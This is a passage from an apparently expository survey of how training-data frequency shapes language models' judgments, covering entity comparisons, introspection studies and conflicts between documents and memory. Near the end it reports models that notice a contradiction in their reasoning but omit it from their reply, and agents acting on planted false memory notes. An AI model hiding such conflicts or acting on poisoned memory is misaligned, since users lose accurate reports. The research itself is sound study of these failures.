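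The researchers asked each model about popularity in two ways. In the first, the model scored one entity at a time from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three scores. In the second, the model chose the more popular of two entities of the same type and briefly justified its choice, and the researchers took the majority of three answers. They then used Bradley–Terry, a standard statistical model, to turn these choices into a ranking. It gives every entity a strength *s*, assumes that entity *i* beats entity *j* with probability *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*), and finds the strengths that best fit the results.

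The table gives the correlation of each ranking with exposure, averaged over the five types. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Ranking | All entities | Rare half | Common half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
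| 32B model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The larger model's judgments followed exposure more closely, especially when it gave scores. Pairwise comparisons also followed exposure more closely than scores did. Mozafari and colleagues think comparisons reveal a model's prior more faithfully, but the difference may instead come from averaging. With 400 entities of each type, every entity appears in 399 pairs, so random errors average out far more than they do over three scores.

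The correlation of 0.795 is inflated because the sample includes only the rarest and most common entities. A model that could only tell the rare half from the common half, and ranked entities at random within each, would score 0.75, since three quarters of the variation in rank is between the halves. The correlations within each half are much lower, and they better show how finely the model's judgments follow the counts.

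Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments align more closely with exposure than with Wikipedia popularity. But they report only correlations with exposure, and the comparison also requires the correlation between the models' judgments and Wikipedia page views. Even a perfect judge of popularity would largely agree with exposure, because people write about what interests them.

### Mention counts as a guess about size

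Frequency bias is easier to recognize when the question has a right answer that doesn't depend on what people write. France occurs 211.5 million times in the pretraining text of OLMo 2 and Brazil 67.3 million times, but Brazil has about fifteen times the area. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons like this to follow how a model's way of choosing changes during training.

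They first trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on natural text and some artificial sentences stating which of two countries was larger. At each checkpoint they fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from which country had appeared more often in the training text, which came first in the prompt, and which was really larger. They measured how much the regression depended on each predictor by dropping it. Mention counts mattered most at first, then position in the prompt, and finally true size. The models reached the last phase only when the artificial sentences made up at least 0.1% of the training text. With 0.01%, the models kept choosing by position.

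Chan and colleagues tested whether the counts caused the first phase by training models on text selected to mention all countries about equally often. These models relied much less on frequency and learned to compare sizes sooner. This is better causal evidence than a correlation, although selecting different documents also changed the topics in the training data.

The phases came in the same order in the OLMo 2 models, which weren't trained on artificial sentences. On country area, the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got past choosing by position. The 13-billion-parameter version began to use true size after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter version after 400 billion. Frequency still had some influence late in the training of the small models, whose accuracy was higher when the right answer was the more common name.

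With no other information about two countries, a model should guess that the one mentioned more often is larger. Across 215 countries and territories, the logarithms of mentions and area correlate at 0.62. If both logarithms follow a normal distribution, the more mentioned of two random countries will be the larger about 71% of the time.

However, a model that treats familiarity as evidence about size should choose the *less* mentioned country when asked which is smaller. The earliest public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model did not do this. Chan and colleagues tested nine comparisons, such as area and birth year, in both directions. Mention counts were the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. The early model gave the familiar name more probability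 whatever the question was, so it was apparently not treating familiarity as evidence about size.

Fully trained models can also make choices that contradict their own numerical answers. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models for numbers such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, and asked separately which river was longer. Comparing a model's numbers gave the correct ranking more often than asking it to choose directly. On a set of questions balanced so that popularity favored the right answer half the time, models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger entity was also the more popular one. Word order had a larger effect. One small model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity appeared in the position it tended to choose.

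Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their own numbers more when those numbers were accurate, while models with 7 or 8 billion did not. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to a model setting aside a shortcut when it has something better. But better evidence can outweigh a prior that hasn't changed, as in the example of the 29 letters. All the models used their own numbers more consistently when they wrote out their reasoning first.

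### One fact in two orders

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, found that when one name is much more common than the other, models accept a relationship stated in one order and reject it in reverse. OLMo 2 13B agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. The two statements are equivalent, so no belief about the world could justify accepting only one.

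A larger test used married couples in which one name occurred at least 100,000 times in an open corpus and the other at most 1,000 times. OLMo 2 32B accepted 70.9% of 1,005 such marriages when the more common name came first and 45.0% when the rarer name came first. This gap of 26 percentage points shrank to 18 when the rarer name occurred 1,000 to 10,000 times, and to 9 when it occurred 10,000 to 100,000 times. When both names were common, the difference was not significant.

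He and colleagues suggest that famous people are more often the subjects of sentences, so the model has had more practice at predicting what follows their names. But every marriage in the test was real, so a general tendency to say yes after a famous name would produce the same gap. Testing false marriages, with the names in both orders, would show whether the model recognizes the fact or just tends to say yes after a famous name. Either explanation makes this a frequency bias, which a model could in principle detect by comparing its answers to the question in both orders.

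### Popular wrong answers

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, report a dramatic bias in multiple-choice questions, but much of it follows from how they built the test. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and wrote several versions of each question, with the same right answer and different wrong ones. In one version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right one, so almost any error meant choosing a more popular option. On questions that five models had answered correctly without any options, 99.8% of the models' errors in this version were of this kind.

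A fairer measure is whether accuracy changes with the popularity of the wrong options. These are the percentages of correct answers on one set of questions:

| Model | Random wrong options | More popular than the truth | Less popular than the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
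| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

If popular wrong options drew models away from the correct answer, scores in the middle column should be the lowest. They are for Claude and Gemini, by six or seven points, but not for the four small models as a group. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name is easy to rule out when it has no connection to the question. Another version, with one very popular wrong option and two moderately popular ones, did lower the small models' scores by three to six points. So the bias seems to be real, but its effect is several points, far smaller than the 99.8% suggests.

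They also found that about 29% of the errors on the version with popular wrong options were on questions the same model got right when the wrong options were obscure. The model could therefore reach the right answer to those questions, but this doesn't show that popularity caused the errors. The small models' total accuracy was about the same in both versions, so they must have got roughly as many questions right with the popular options but wrong with the obscure ones.

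### Knowing a prior or being captive to it

None of these experiments can show whether a model recognizes its prior. A historian who has read mostly about France might judge it larger than another country because its name comes to mind more easily, yet she might also know that her reading was lopsided. We would have to ask her separately about her reading to find out.

For a model, the second question is which of the two countries its training text mentions more often. The true answers here are Brazil for size and France for mentions, which gives four possible results:

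| Larger country | More often mentioned | What the two answers suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | France | The model separates size from exposure |
| France | France | It can report the skew but doesn't correct for it |
| Brazil | Brazil | It knows the sizes but not the skew |
| France | Brazil | It knows neither |

One pair of countries would prove little, because a model may know Brazil's area so well that exposure never affected its answer. More informative pairs are those where the model is unsure which country is larger and the smaller one appears more often in the training data. One could then ask the model which answers it trusts least. If it can detect the effect of its prior, it should pick the answers where it chose the more familiar name with little other evidence.

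*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) comes close to testing whether models can report that their judgments follow training counts. Its method, meant to make output more varied, has a model list several possible answers with a probability for each. When Claude 4 Sonnet did this for the names of US states, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, nearly matched how often each state occurs in RedPajama, a public dataset of mostly web text. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.12. When the prompt simply asked for a state, the model kept answering California and Texas, so its stated probabilities matched the web text much better than they matched its own answers.

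This result is suggestive, but it isn't a report of training frequencies, because nobody asked the model about its training text. RedPajama may also differ from the text Anthropic used. And since large states get more mentions, a model could come close to the mention counts by knowing state populations.

The network does contain traces of how often terms appeared in training, which a model might draw on. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses how neatly a model's internal activations encode relations involving a term to predict, with some accuracy, how often that term appeared. The method was worse at predicting how often two terms appeared together, the count that matters for many facts. A trace that a researcher can detect may also have no effect on what the model says about itself.

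A model can learn general remarks about its own skews from post-training as well as from papers about bias. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an open pretraining corpus, but is common in post-training data. An assistant that says its training text over-represents English may be repeating a remark it learned in a similar way. Using a second model to grade such statements can add to the error. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of behavior converged with the rated models' self-reports, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

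### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model may correctly answer that its training text mentions France more often than Brazil, but any broadly trained model could give the same answer about any other model trained on English web text. Experiments on introspection try to rule out this kind of outside knowledge with a cross-prediction control. If model A has special access to itself, it should predict its own behavior better than model B can, even when B has every other advantage.

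In 2024, researchers finetuned models (trained them further on a narrower task) to answer questions about what they would do. One question gave a prompt and asked for the second character of the model's own reply. The models predicted their own replies better than other models did, even though the other models had been trained on the same facts about those replies. The researchers concluded that models have privileged access to their own behavior, meaning knowledge of it that doesn't come from training data.

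*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objects that models A and B also differed in many other ways. If they learned from different data, A may predict itself well only because it answers both the original question and the question about how it would answer in its own style. The best comparison is with a different model that is almost identical to A.

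Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and no special training. Some of the OLMo models differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For each item, they measured a model's preference in two ways, by comparing the probabilities it gave to two sentences or two continuations of a sentence, and by asking it which was better. They then checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched another model's.

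The models' answers showed no sign of special access to their own probabilities. On grammar, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and its answers matched the probabilities of a very similar model about as well. The answers carried some information, since they matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched the model's own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict. The result was the same for predicting words, including in nonsense text with no right answer, and among models with more than 70 billion parameters.

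This is closely relevant to priors because a model's preference between two continuations is a small part of its prior. However, the prompts included questions such as which word was a better continuation, which a model can answer from its knowledge of English without using any knowledge of its own tendencies. A model might therefore fail the test even if it could say which word it would write.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked more directly about the model's own behavior, again without finetuning for the cross-model test. They used four tasks:

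- predicting a word at a given place in the reply the model was about to write;
- predicting what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length;
- working out which of five similar questions had produced one of its replies;
- writing clues from which a fresh copy of itself could guess a secret word.

Models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). If self-prediction had no advantage, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

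| What the model had to predict | Finetuned for it? | Comparison | Advantage for itself? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Properties of its replies (2024) | Yes | Different models trained on the same facts | Yes |
| Its preferences between sentences and words (2025) | No | Models from near-twins to unrelated ones | No |
| Its words, choices, prompts and clues (2026) | No | Other models, with no adjustment for similarity | Yes |

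The three results are compatible, because the two positive ones lack the control that produced the negative one, and the negative one comes from questions that didn't ask about the model itself. Running the four tasks of Naphade and colleagues on pairs of near-twins would show which of these differences matters.

Naphade and colleagues offer some evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of comparison model. They asked GPT-5.2 to predict what it would choose in a dilemma after long reasoning, and its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. But in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the dilemma, which they think led to a more careful analysis. If so, the request may have improved the model's judgment without giving it any insight into itself.

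In another experiment they trained Qwen3-8B to produce labels, chosen at random from a list of fifty, as the first or second word after a prompt. The model then became better at naming the label it would produce, although it had not been trained to answer that question. General knowledge can't supply a random label, so the answer must have come from the model's training. The model may still be relying on a simple association, in which the same prompt leads to the same label whether the model is replying or predicting its reply.

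*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests self-knowledge without relying on what models say about themselves. In its game, a model sees how often a teammate answers correctly, then decides whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. Models released since early 2024 show increasing signs of using their own confidence to decide. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and its passing a question reached about 0.5 after adjusting for how hard the question looked. This self-knowledge is useful, but it would not catch a popular falsehood, because repetition makes a model confident. The model would answer a question about breaking a mirror, where the popular answer is a superstition, and pass one about an obscure river to its teammate.

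The near-twin control is also too strict if the question is whether a model knows what it read. Two models that differ only in their random starting numbers have read the same text, so they should give the same answer about it, and a tie would not be evidence against either. A more informative comparison would train one model on text that mentions France more often and another on text that mentions Brazil more often, then ask each which country appeared more in its training text. Chan and colleagues have already trained models on text with different counts. But at 163 million parameters, those models needed artificial sentences to learn which country is larger, and are unlikely to understand a question about their own training.

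## Prompts that tell or show the model that its prior is wrong

A prompt can tell a model how it is biased or give it evidence against its prior, so that the model only has to correct its answer. How much it should correct depends on the task. When a rule or premise determines the answer, as in a cipher, the model should set its prior aside. When a document contradicts something the model learned in training, the prior may be right and the document wrong.

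### Telling Llama 3 to ignore its prior

Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the coded word "jogjefm" and asked it to move each letter back one place in the alphabet. The model correctly wrote down i, n, f, i, d, e and l, and then answered "infield". The correct answer, "infidel", starts with the token "inf", but the model produced the more likely "in" and followed it with "field".

The researchers used three tasks in which common answers tend to displace correct ones: decoding ciphers, counting identical letters, and joining the first letters of several words into an acronym. Their two main remedies were ending the prompt with "do not rely on your prior knowledge" (adding "on the output" for ciphers) and finetuning either the whole network or a single layer on a few thousand examples of the task. They kept every test answer out of the training examples so that the model couldn't succeed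 by memorizing them.

| Task | Original model | With the instruction | Whole network finetuned | Best single layer finetuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting | 11.5% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 72.3% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Ciphers | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

The instruction contains no information about any particular answer, so the gains support the researchers' view that the model could already solve many of these problems. They had hypothesized that models have some knowledge of their own priors, which an instruction like this could draw on.

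The gains could also come from models following a hint. A model can infer from the added sentence that the obvious answer is probably wrong, and post-training rewards acting on such hints. Zhang and colleagues compared the instruction with no instruction, so a request to count carefully might have worked just as well. The averages could also hide overcorrection, since only about one list in ten had a length that was a multiple of ten.

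The cipher results are the hardest to reconcile with self-knowledge. In the "infidel" example, the correct letters were already written out, so a model that knew it favored common words would only have had to copy them. Yet the instruction raised accuracy on ciphers by just 2.6 percentage points, which may be due to chance.

To find where the prior acts in the network, the researchers asked the model to guess the decoded word before it saw any code, so its ranking of the possible first tokens reflected its prior. They then gave it 10,000 real ciphers and used the logit lens, which converts the activity at an intermediate layer into the ranking of next tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. Most of the 32 layers matched the prior's ranking on either nearly all the ciphers or almost none. This shows which layers contain a trace of the prior, but those layers don't necessarily cause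 the error.

Finetuning gives better evidence that the model had the ability all along. After finetuning, the model's accuracy at counting fell gradually as the lists grew longer, with no peaks at multiples of ten. Finetuning also helped much less on two tasks where the prior matters little, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. If it had mainly taught new skills, those tasks should have improved about as much. But finetuning is an outside correction. The researchers spread the lengths of the training lists evenly from 1 to 100, which could have flattened the model's prior over numbers without enabling it to notice that the old prior was skewed.

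Two attempts to weaken the prior by altering the network's internal activity, each along a single direction, did not work. The first used a direction that, in earlier work, had switched a model between relying on its memory and relying on its prompt. Accuracy fell to 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms. The second removed a direction associated with how common each token is in web text. This raised counting to 19.8% but cut acronyms to 6.7%, about half the original score. So "infield" apparently does not come from a general preference for common tokens that one adjustment can remove.

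### A coin's bias, stated and shown

Telling a model about a bias can have a very different effect from showing it examples. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, using coin flips, where one can calculate how much the evidence should change the model's predictions.

The researchers first measured the probability of "heads" after each of 50 variants of "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favored heads. They then stated the coin's bias in the prompt, for example that it landed on heads 20% of the time. This had little effect on models without post-training, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Post-trained models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

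Next, the prompt listed the results of actual flips. A standard way to do the calculation treats the prior as a number of imaginary flips, *a* heads and *b* tails. After *k* heads in *n* real flips, the probability of heads on the next one is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose the prior counts as much as having already seen seven heads and three tails, and the coin really lands on heads 20% of the time. After 10 flips with two heads, the estimate is 9/20, or 45%. After 100 flips with 20 heads, it is 27/110, or about 25%, so the prior still has a small effect.

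The models behaved roughly like this. Seeing three flips noticeably improved their estimates, though even after 100 flips the estimates did not fully match the coin's bias. In another test, the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through 100 flips, and the models adjusted faster than the formula predicts. A version of the formula in which every earlier flip, real or imaginary, loses a little weight at each step fit their behavior better. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors came mostly from poor priors, not faulty updating.

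As in the example of the 29 letters, the evidence can outweigh a prior without the model recognizing that the prior is wrong. One could test for this recognition by following the series with a second coin. A model that had learned that its prior was wrong should start near 50%, while one that had only learned about the first coin should return to 70% or so. The models in this study had at most 12 billion parameters, so current assistants may respond more to a stated bias than these models did.

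### Premises that contradict the world

Tests from 2026 gave stronger models a harder version of the same problem, requiring them to reason from a premise that conflicts with what they know. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) suggests that models may struggle with this because training data record what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. This explanation is incomplete because the web also contains fiction and alternative histories, but factual text is far more common.

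In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) altered a football database by swapping the capitals of countries, the stadiums of clubs and the birth dates of players, while keeping it internally consistent. They then asked models the same 214 questions about each version and told them to use only the tables supplied. Some questions required reading one cell. Others required following a link between tables, such as from a player to his country's capital, and the hardest also involved ordering events in time or comparing several records. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the real database and then for the altered one.

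| Model | One cell | Linked tables | Linked tables and time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98 / 100 | 95 / 89 | 95 / 89 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 / 100 | 95 / 85 | 77 / 58 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98 / 97 | 90 / 70 | 66 / 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89 / 69 | 78 / 35 | 41 / 31 |

The better models read altered cells without difficulty, but they did worse with altered values than with the original ones when the reasoning took several steps. Wang and Liu found that the explanations for changed answers often relied on real-world facts.

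However, the prior probably does less harm than the gap suggests. On the real database, memory and the tables agree, so a model that can't follow the links may still give the capital of Spain from memory. Altering the database removes that help, so accuracy would fall even if the prior never displaced a correct answer. Wang and Liu plan to test the models without any tables to measure how much they can answer from memory.

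The scoring may also add to the gap. GPT-4o judged the answers, and *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that GPT-4o's own knowledge can distort its judgments. In one example, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and a model repeated the advice as the task required. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful. However, Wang and Liu revised their judge's instructions after checking its decisions by hand, and the near-perfect marks it gave for altered single cells suggest that it could accept simple falsehoods.

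In some tasks, the prior that the model must set aside is common sense. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) collected 40 published findings about the effects of policies, including some that contradict what most people would expect. For instance, when daycare centers began fining parents who picked up their children late, lateness increased. Four models had to give the direction of each effect under five styles of prompt.

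On questions with three possible answers (increase, decrease or no significant change), asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious findings but only 13.8 for counterintuitive ones. This may be because the first step already contains the intuitive mistake and the later steps build on it. But averaged over all the prompts, models did about as well on counterintuitive findings (69% correct) as on obvious ones (68.2%). The step-by-step comparison also includes just eight counterintuitive findings, and three human annotators agreed only moderately well about which findings were counterintuitive.

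GPT-5.2 answered 94.5% of those counterintuitive questions correctly, so some models have little trouble with them. The studies may have been in their training data, although a study's citation count did not predict accuracy. One prompt included a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, which lowered accuracy on the counterintuitive questions from 70% to 41.6%. When the prompt contradicted their answers, the models abandoned correct answers as well as intuitive ones.

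WhatIfBench contains 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) score each answer by breaking it into causal steps and checking that the text supports each one, and by grading it against a list of points that a good answer to that question should cover. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11.

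These low scores are weak evidence about priors, because an answer can lose points just for being incomplete. Departures from the premise are more relevant. They occurred in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's answers that scored below 60, and in 30% to 39% of the other models'. Missing causal steps were more common in every model, so reverting to the real world is a failing but not the main reason models do badly on this benchmark.

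### How researchers set documents against memory

In all these tasks, the prompt or the published record determines which answer is right. But when a document contradicts a model's prior, either may be wrong. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and most study it by first asking the model a question without any document. They then write a text that supports a different answer, place it before the question, and record whether the model gives the document's answer, its earlier answer or neither.

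Whether models follow a document over their own answers depends a good deal on how the document is written. In one early study, which replaced a name in an existing passage, models kept their own answers about 47% of the time. In another, which used freshly written passages, they followed the document about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to coherence, since a passage with one name swapped still contains details that fit the original person.

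His own experiment used 450 questions and one-sentence contradictions, such as the false claim that David Nutter directed the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model's own answer appeared earlier in the conversation, these figures fell to about 85%. That drop reflects the model's tendency to stick to its earlier text as much as its knowledge.

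The instruction had an even larger effect. Jeripity Venkata tested two instructions on 100 of the questions, first telling the models to use only the document, and separately telling them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. With the first, all five models gave the document's answer essentially every time. With the second, GPT-5.5 gave it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

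The commercial models evidently still had their original answers and could produce them on request. When they repeat a false sentence from the prompt, they may be treating it as an assumption the user wants them to make, without any change of belief. That would be a reasonable way to read a prompt that gives a statement and then asks a question about it.

Models sometimes have trouble setting a document aside. Sun and colleagues kept the conflicts between passage and memory constant and varied what the task required. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it relied too much on the passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. For example, if a model believes that boulders from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible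 contradiction would attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. When the task was to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 relied too much on its memory and scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its knowledge.

These results probably differ from Jeripity Venkata's because the documents differed. His contradictions were bare sentences with names drawn at random, while the plausible passages in *Task Matters* came from collections of questions with more than one well-supported answer. This also affects how to interpret the 33.7%, because Sun and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the model's original belief. A model that switched to another well-supported answer disobeyed the instruction but did not necessarily become less accurate about the world.

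### Which facts resist

Jeripity Venkata distinguishes between the strength of a learned fact and its uniqueness. Strength is how much the model was exposed to the fact, which he estimated from Wikipedia page views. Uniqueness is whether the training text gives one consistent version of the fact or several competing ones, which he estimated from how rarely editors had changed the subject's Wikidata entry. The two measures were unrelated across his 450 questions (a correlation of −0.002), and only strength predicted resistance to a document that contradicted the model's answer. When its own answer was already in the conversation, Claude switched to the document's answer for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the most famous.

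Models can be sensible to yield more readily to a document on obscure subjects. They had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without one, so they often had little reason to prefer their own answer. In a related test, Llama 4 Maverick gave up 83.0% of its wrong answers but only 56.6% of its right ones. But exposure during pretraining also strengthens popular falsehoods, such as the myth that breaking a mirror brings bad luck.

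Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes a different result from her group, which compared facts that never change with facts that change over time or depend on one's point of view. Documents shifted models' answers more easily for the unchanging facts, and a fact's tendency to change predicted resistance to the documents better than its popularity did.

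Meta-level doubt would produce the opposite. A model that accounted for text going out of date would readily accept a new document about who is prime minister and be suspicious of one that changed somebody's birthplace. The two studies disagree about uniqueness perhaps because Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, for which Wikidata edits reflect editors' activity more than changes in the fact.

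Even the effect of exposure isn't universal. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to keep the true answer more often. Seventeen of the models also tended to keep it more often for countries with more common names, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3 14B and 32B. Qwen3's training data contained 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for the older Pythia models, so these two Qwen3 models may have learned even rarely mentioned countries thoroughly. Alternatively, the paper's word frequencies, which came from a general mix of web text, Wikipedia and news, may be a poor guide to Qwen's training data.

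Details with no bearing on the truth had larger effects. In the same model, the rate of remembered answers could differ by 80 percentage points or more depending on whether the prompt asked a question or started the sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is". When the researchers put about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia 2.8B's rate of repeating the false capital rose from 29% to 93%. The same prose lowered the rate in many Qwen3 and Ministral models. Since unrelated text can reverse the outcome, a single experiment of this kind provides very little evidence about how much a model relies on its training.

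Artificial conflicts may also misrepresent ordinary use. Augenstein reports that documents from real searches rarely contradict a model so directly, and that models resist real documents less than artificial ones.

### Named sources and repeated text

*Whose Facts Win?* tests whether language models consider where a document came from, as a sensible reader would. It uses invented people, buildings and products, about which a model can have no prior belief. Schuster, Gautam and Markert showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality. They measured how far attributing the tables to invented sources moved each model's probabilities.

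All the models preferred a table with a source to one without. They usually preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the models could reply that the question had no answer, most seldom did, although nothing in the prompt showed which table was right.

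Repetition overturned this order. The researchers set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from the same social media account. The second copy added no evidence, yet every model now favored the account. They then separated the number of sources from the number of copies:

| What supported the social media version | Average shift from the original preference |
| --- | --- |
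| Two copies of the table, same account | 30.0 points |
| Two copies of the table, different accounts | 33.9 points |
| One copy of the table, naming both accounts | 6.2 points |

A second independent source should count for more than a repeat of the first, but repetition accounted for nearly all of the effect on these models. This is the same mistake as counting 900 copied documents as 900 independent ones, and here the model had every copy and its source in the prompt.

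Warning the models helped only partly. When the researchers told them to assess the sources' credibility and not to let repetition influence the choice, the models moved back toward the government's version, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original order. Finetuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as it had without the repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when government tables were compared with unattributed ones, even though the training examples included no government agencies. The model thus learned to ignore copies it could see in the prompt, but copies it read during pretraining are no longer available for comparison.

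The models' explicit ratings of credibility did not always match their behavior. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model asked directly which of two sources was more credible chose the one it had not favored when resolving conflicts. So a model that says it trusts official statistics more than anonymous posts may still side with the posts when the two conflict.

### Credulity looks like doubt

A model that believes every document would abandon its own answer for a document's, so this behavior alone doesn't show that a model doubts what it learned.

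Suppose two models each favor their own answer by 9 to 1 on the strength of their training text, and both read a document that deserves to count 2 to 1 against it. The credulous model never questions its prior, but it treats any document as 18-to-1 evidence. The doubting model weighs the document correctly. When it recognizes that its belief came from many copies of one source, it first reduces its own odds to even. (All these figures are invented.)

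| Situation | Credulous model | Doubting model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief from copied text, with the document | 2 to 1 for the document | 2 to 1 for the document |
| Well-founded belief, with the document | 2 to 1 for the document | 4.5 to 1 for its own answer |
| Belief from copied text, no document | 9 to 1 for its own answer | Even |

The usual experiment covers only the first row, where the two models are indistinguishable. Telling them apart requires comparing well-founded and badly founded beliefs that the model holds with equal confidence. The last row also helps, because a model that doubts its prior should be less confident even before it reads anything that contradicts that prior.

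*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath et al., 2026) comes close to testing the second row. It uses 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote documents supporting a plausible wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. They did the same on an existing set of conflicts. They resisted more often only on a set whose documents were obviously false.

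Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document contradicted the model's own answer. The models might again have assumed that the user wanted the document's answer, but that can't explain the omission, because pointing out the contradiction would have been useful either way. Models that did point it out usually kept their own answer, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes adopted the document's wrong answer anyway. Gemini and the two open models also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their replies, so a model can notice a contradiction without telling the user.

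Making models distrust everything doesn't solve the problem. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) studied AI agents that used notes stored in their memory to make decisions, such as who should have access to a system. When a false note was worded firmly, the agents acted on it with confidence in 50% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A label telling them to distrust the note reduced this to zero, but only because they refused to base any decision on a labeled note, true or false. They could tell true notes from false ones once they had an official directory to check them against.

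A language model needs something like that directory for its own beliefs, and its confidence in each belief is one candidate. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes replacing fixed rules, such as always following the document, with an explicit prior on how far to trust the context. Its method attaches a learned confidence to each fact that the model states from memory and includes both the model's version and the document's in the answer. This would at least stop a weak document from overriding a well-founded belief.

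Weighing documents against a model's confidence would help with frequency bias only if confidence reflected more than familiarity. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence ratings with how famous the subject was and whether the model had known the fact. The models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among obscure subjects, models were slightly more confident when they had known the fact, but this accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Claude's ratings followed fame and knowledge equally, while those of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed fame more closely. A system that weighed documents against ratings like these would be least likely to revise its beliefs about the subjects its training text mentioned most.

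## Deference to text already written, and entrenchment during reasoning

The models that Jeripity Venkata tested adopted a document's false answer less often when their own answer was already in the conversation. A model reconsiders an answer by writing more text after it, so if it tends to continue in line with what it has written, asking it to think again may only produce more reasons for the first answer.

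### Why a predictor agrees with its own text

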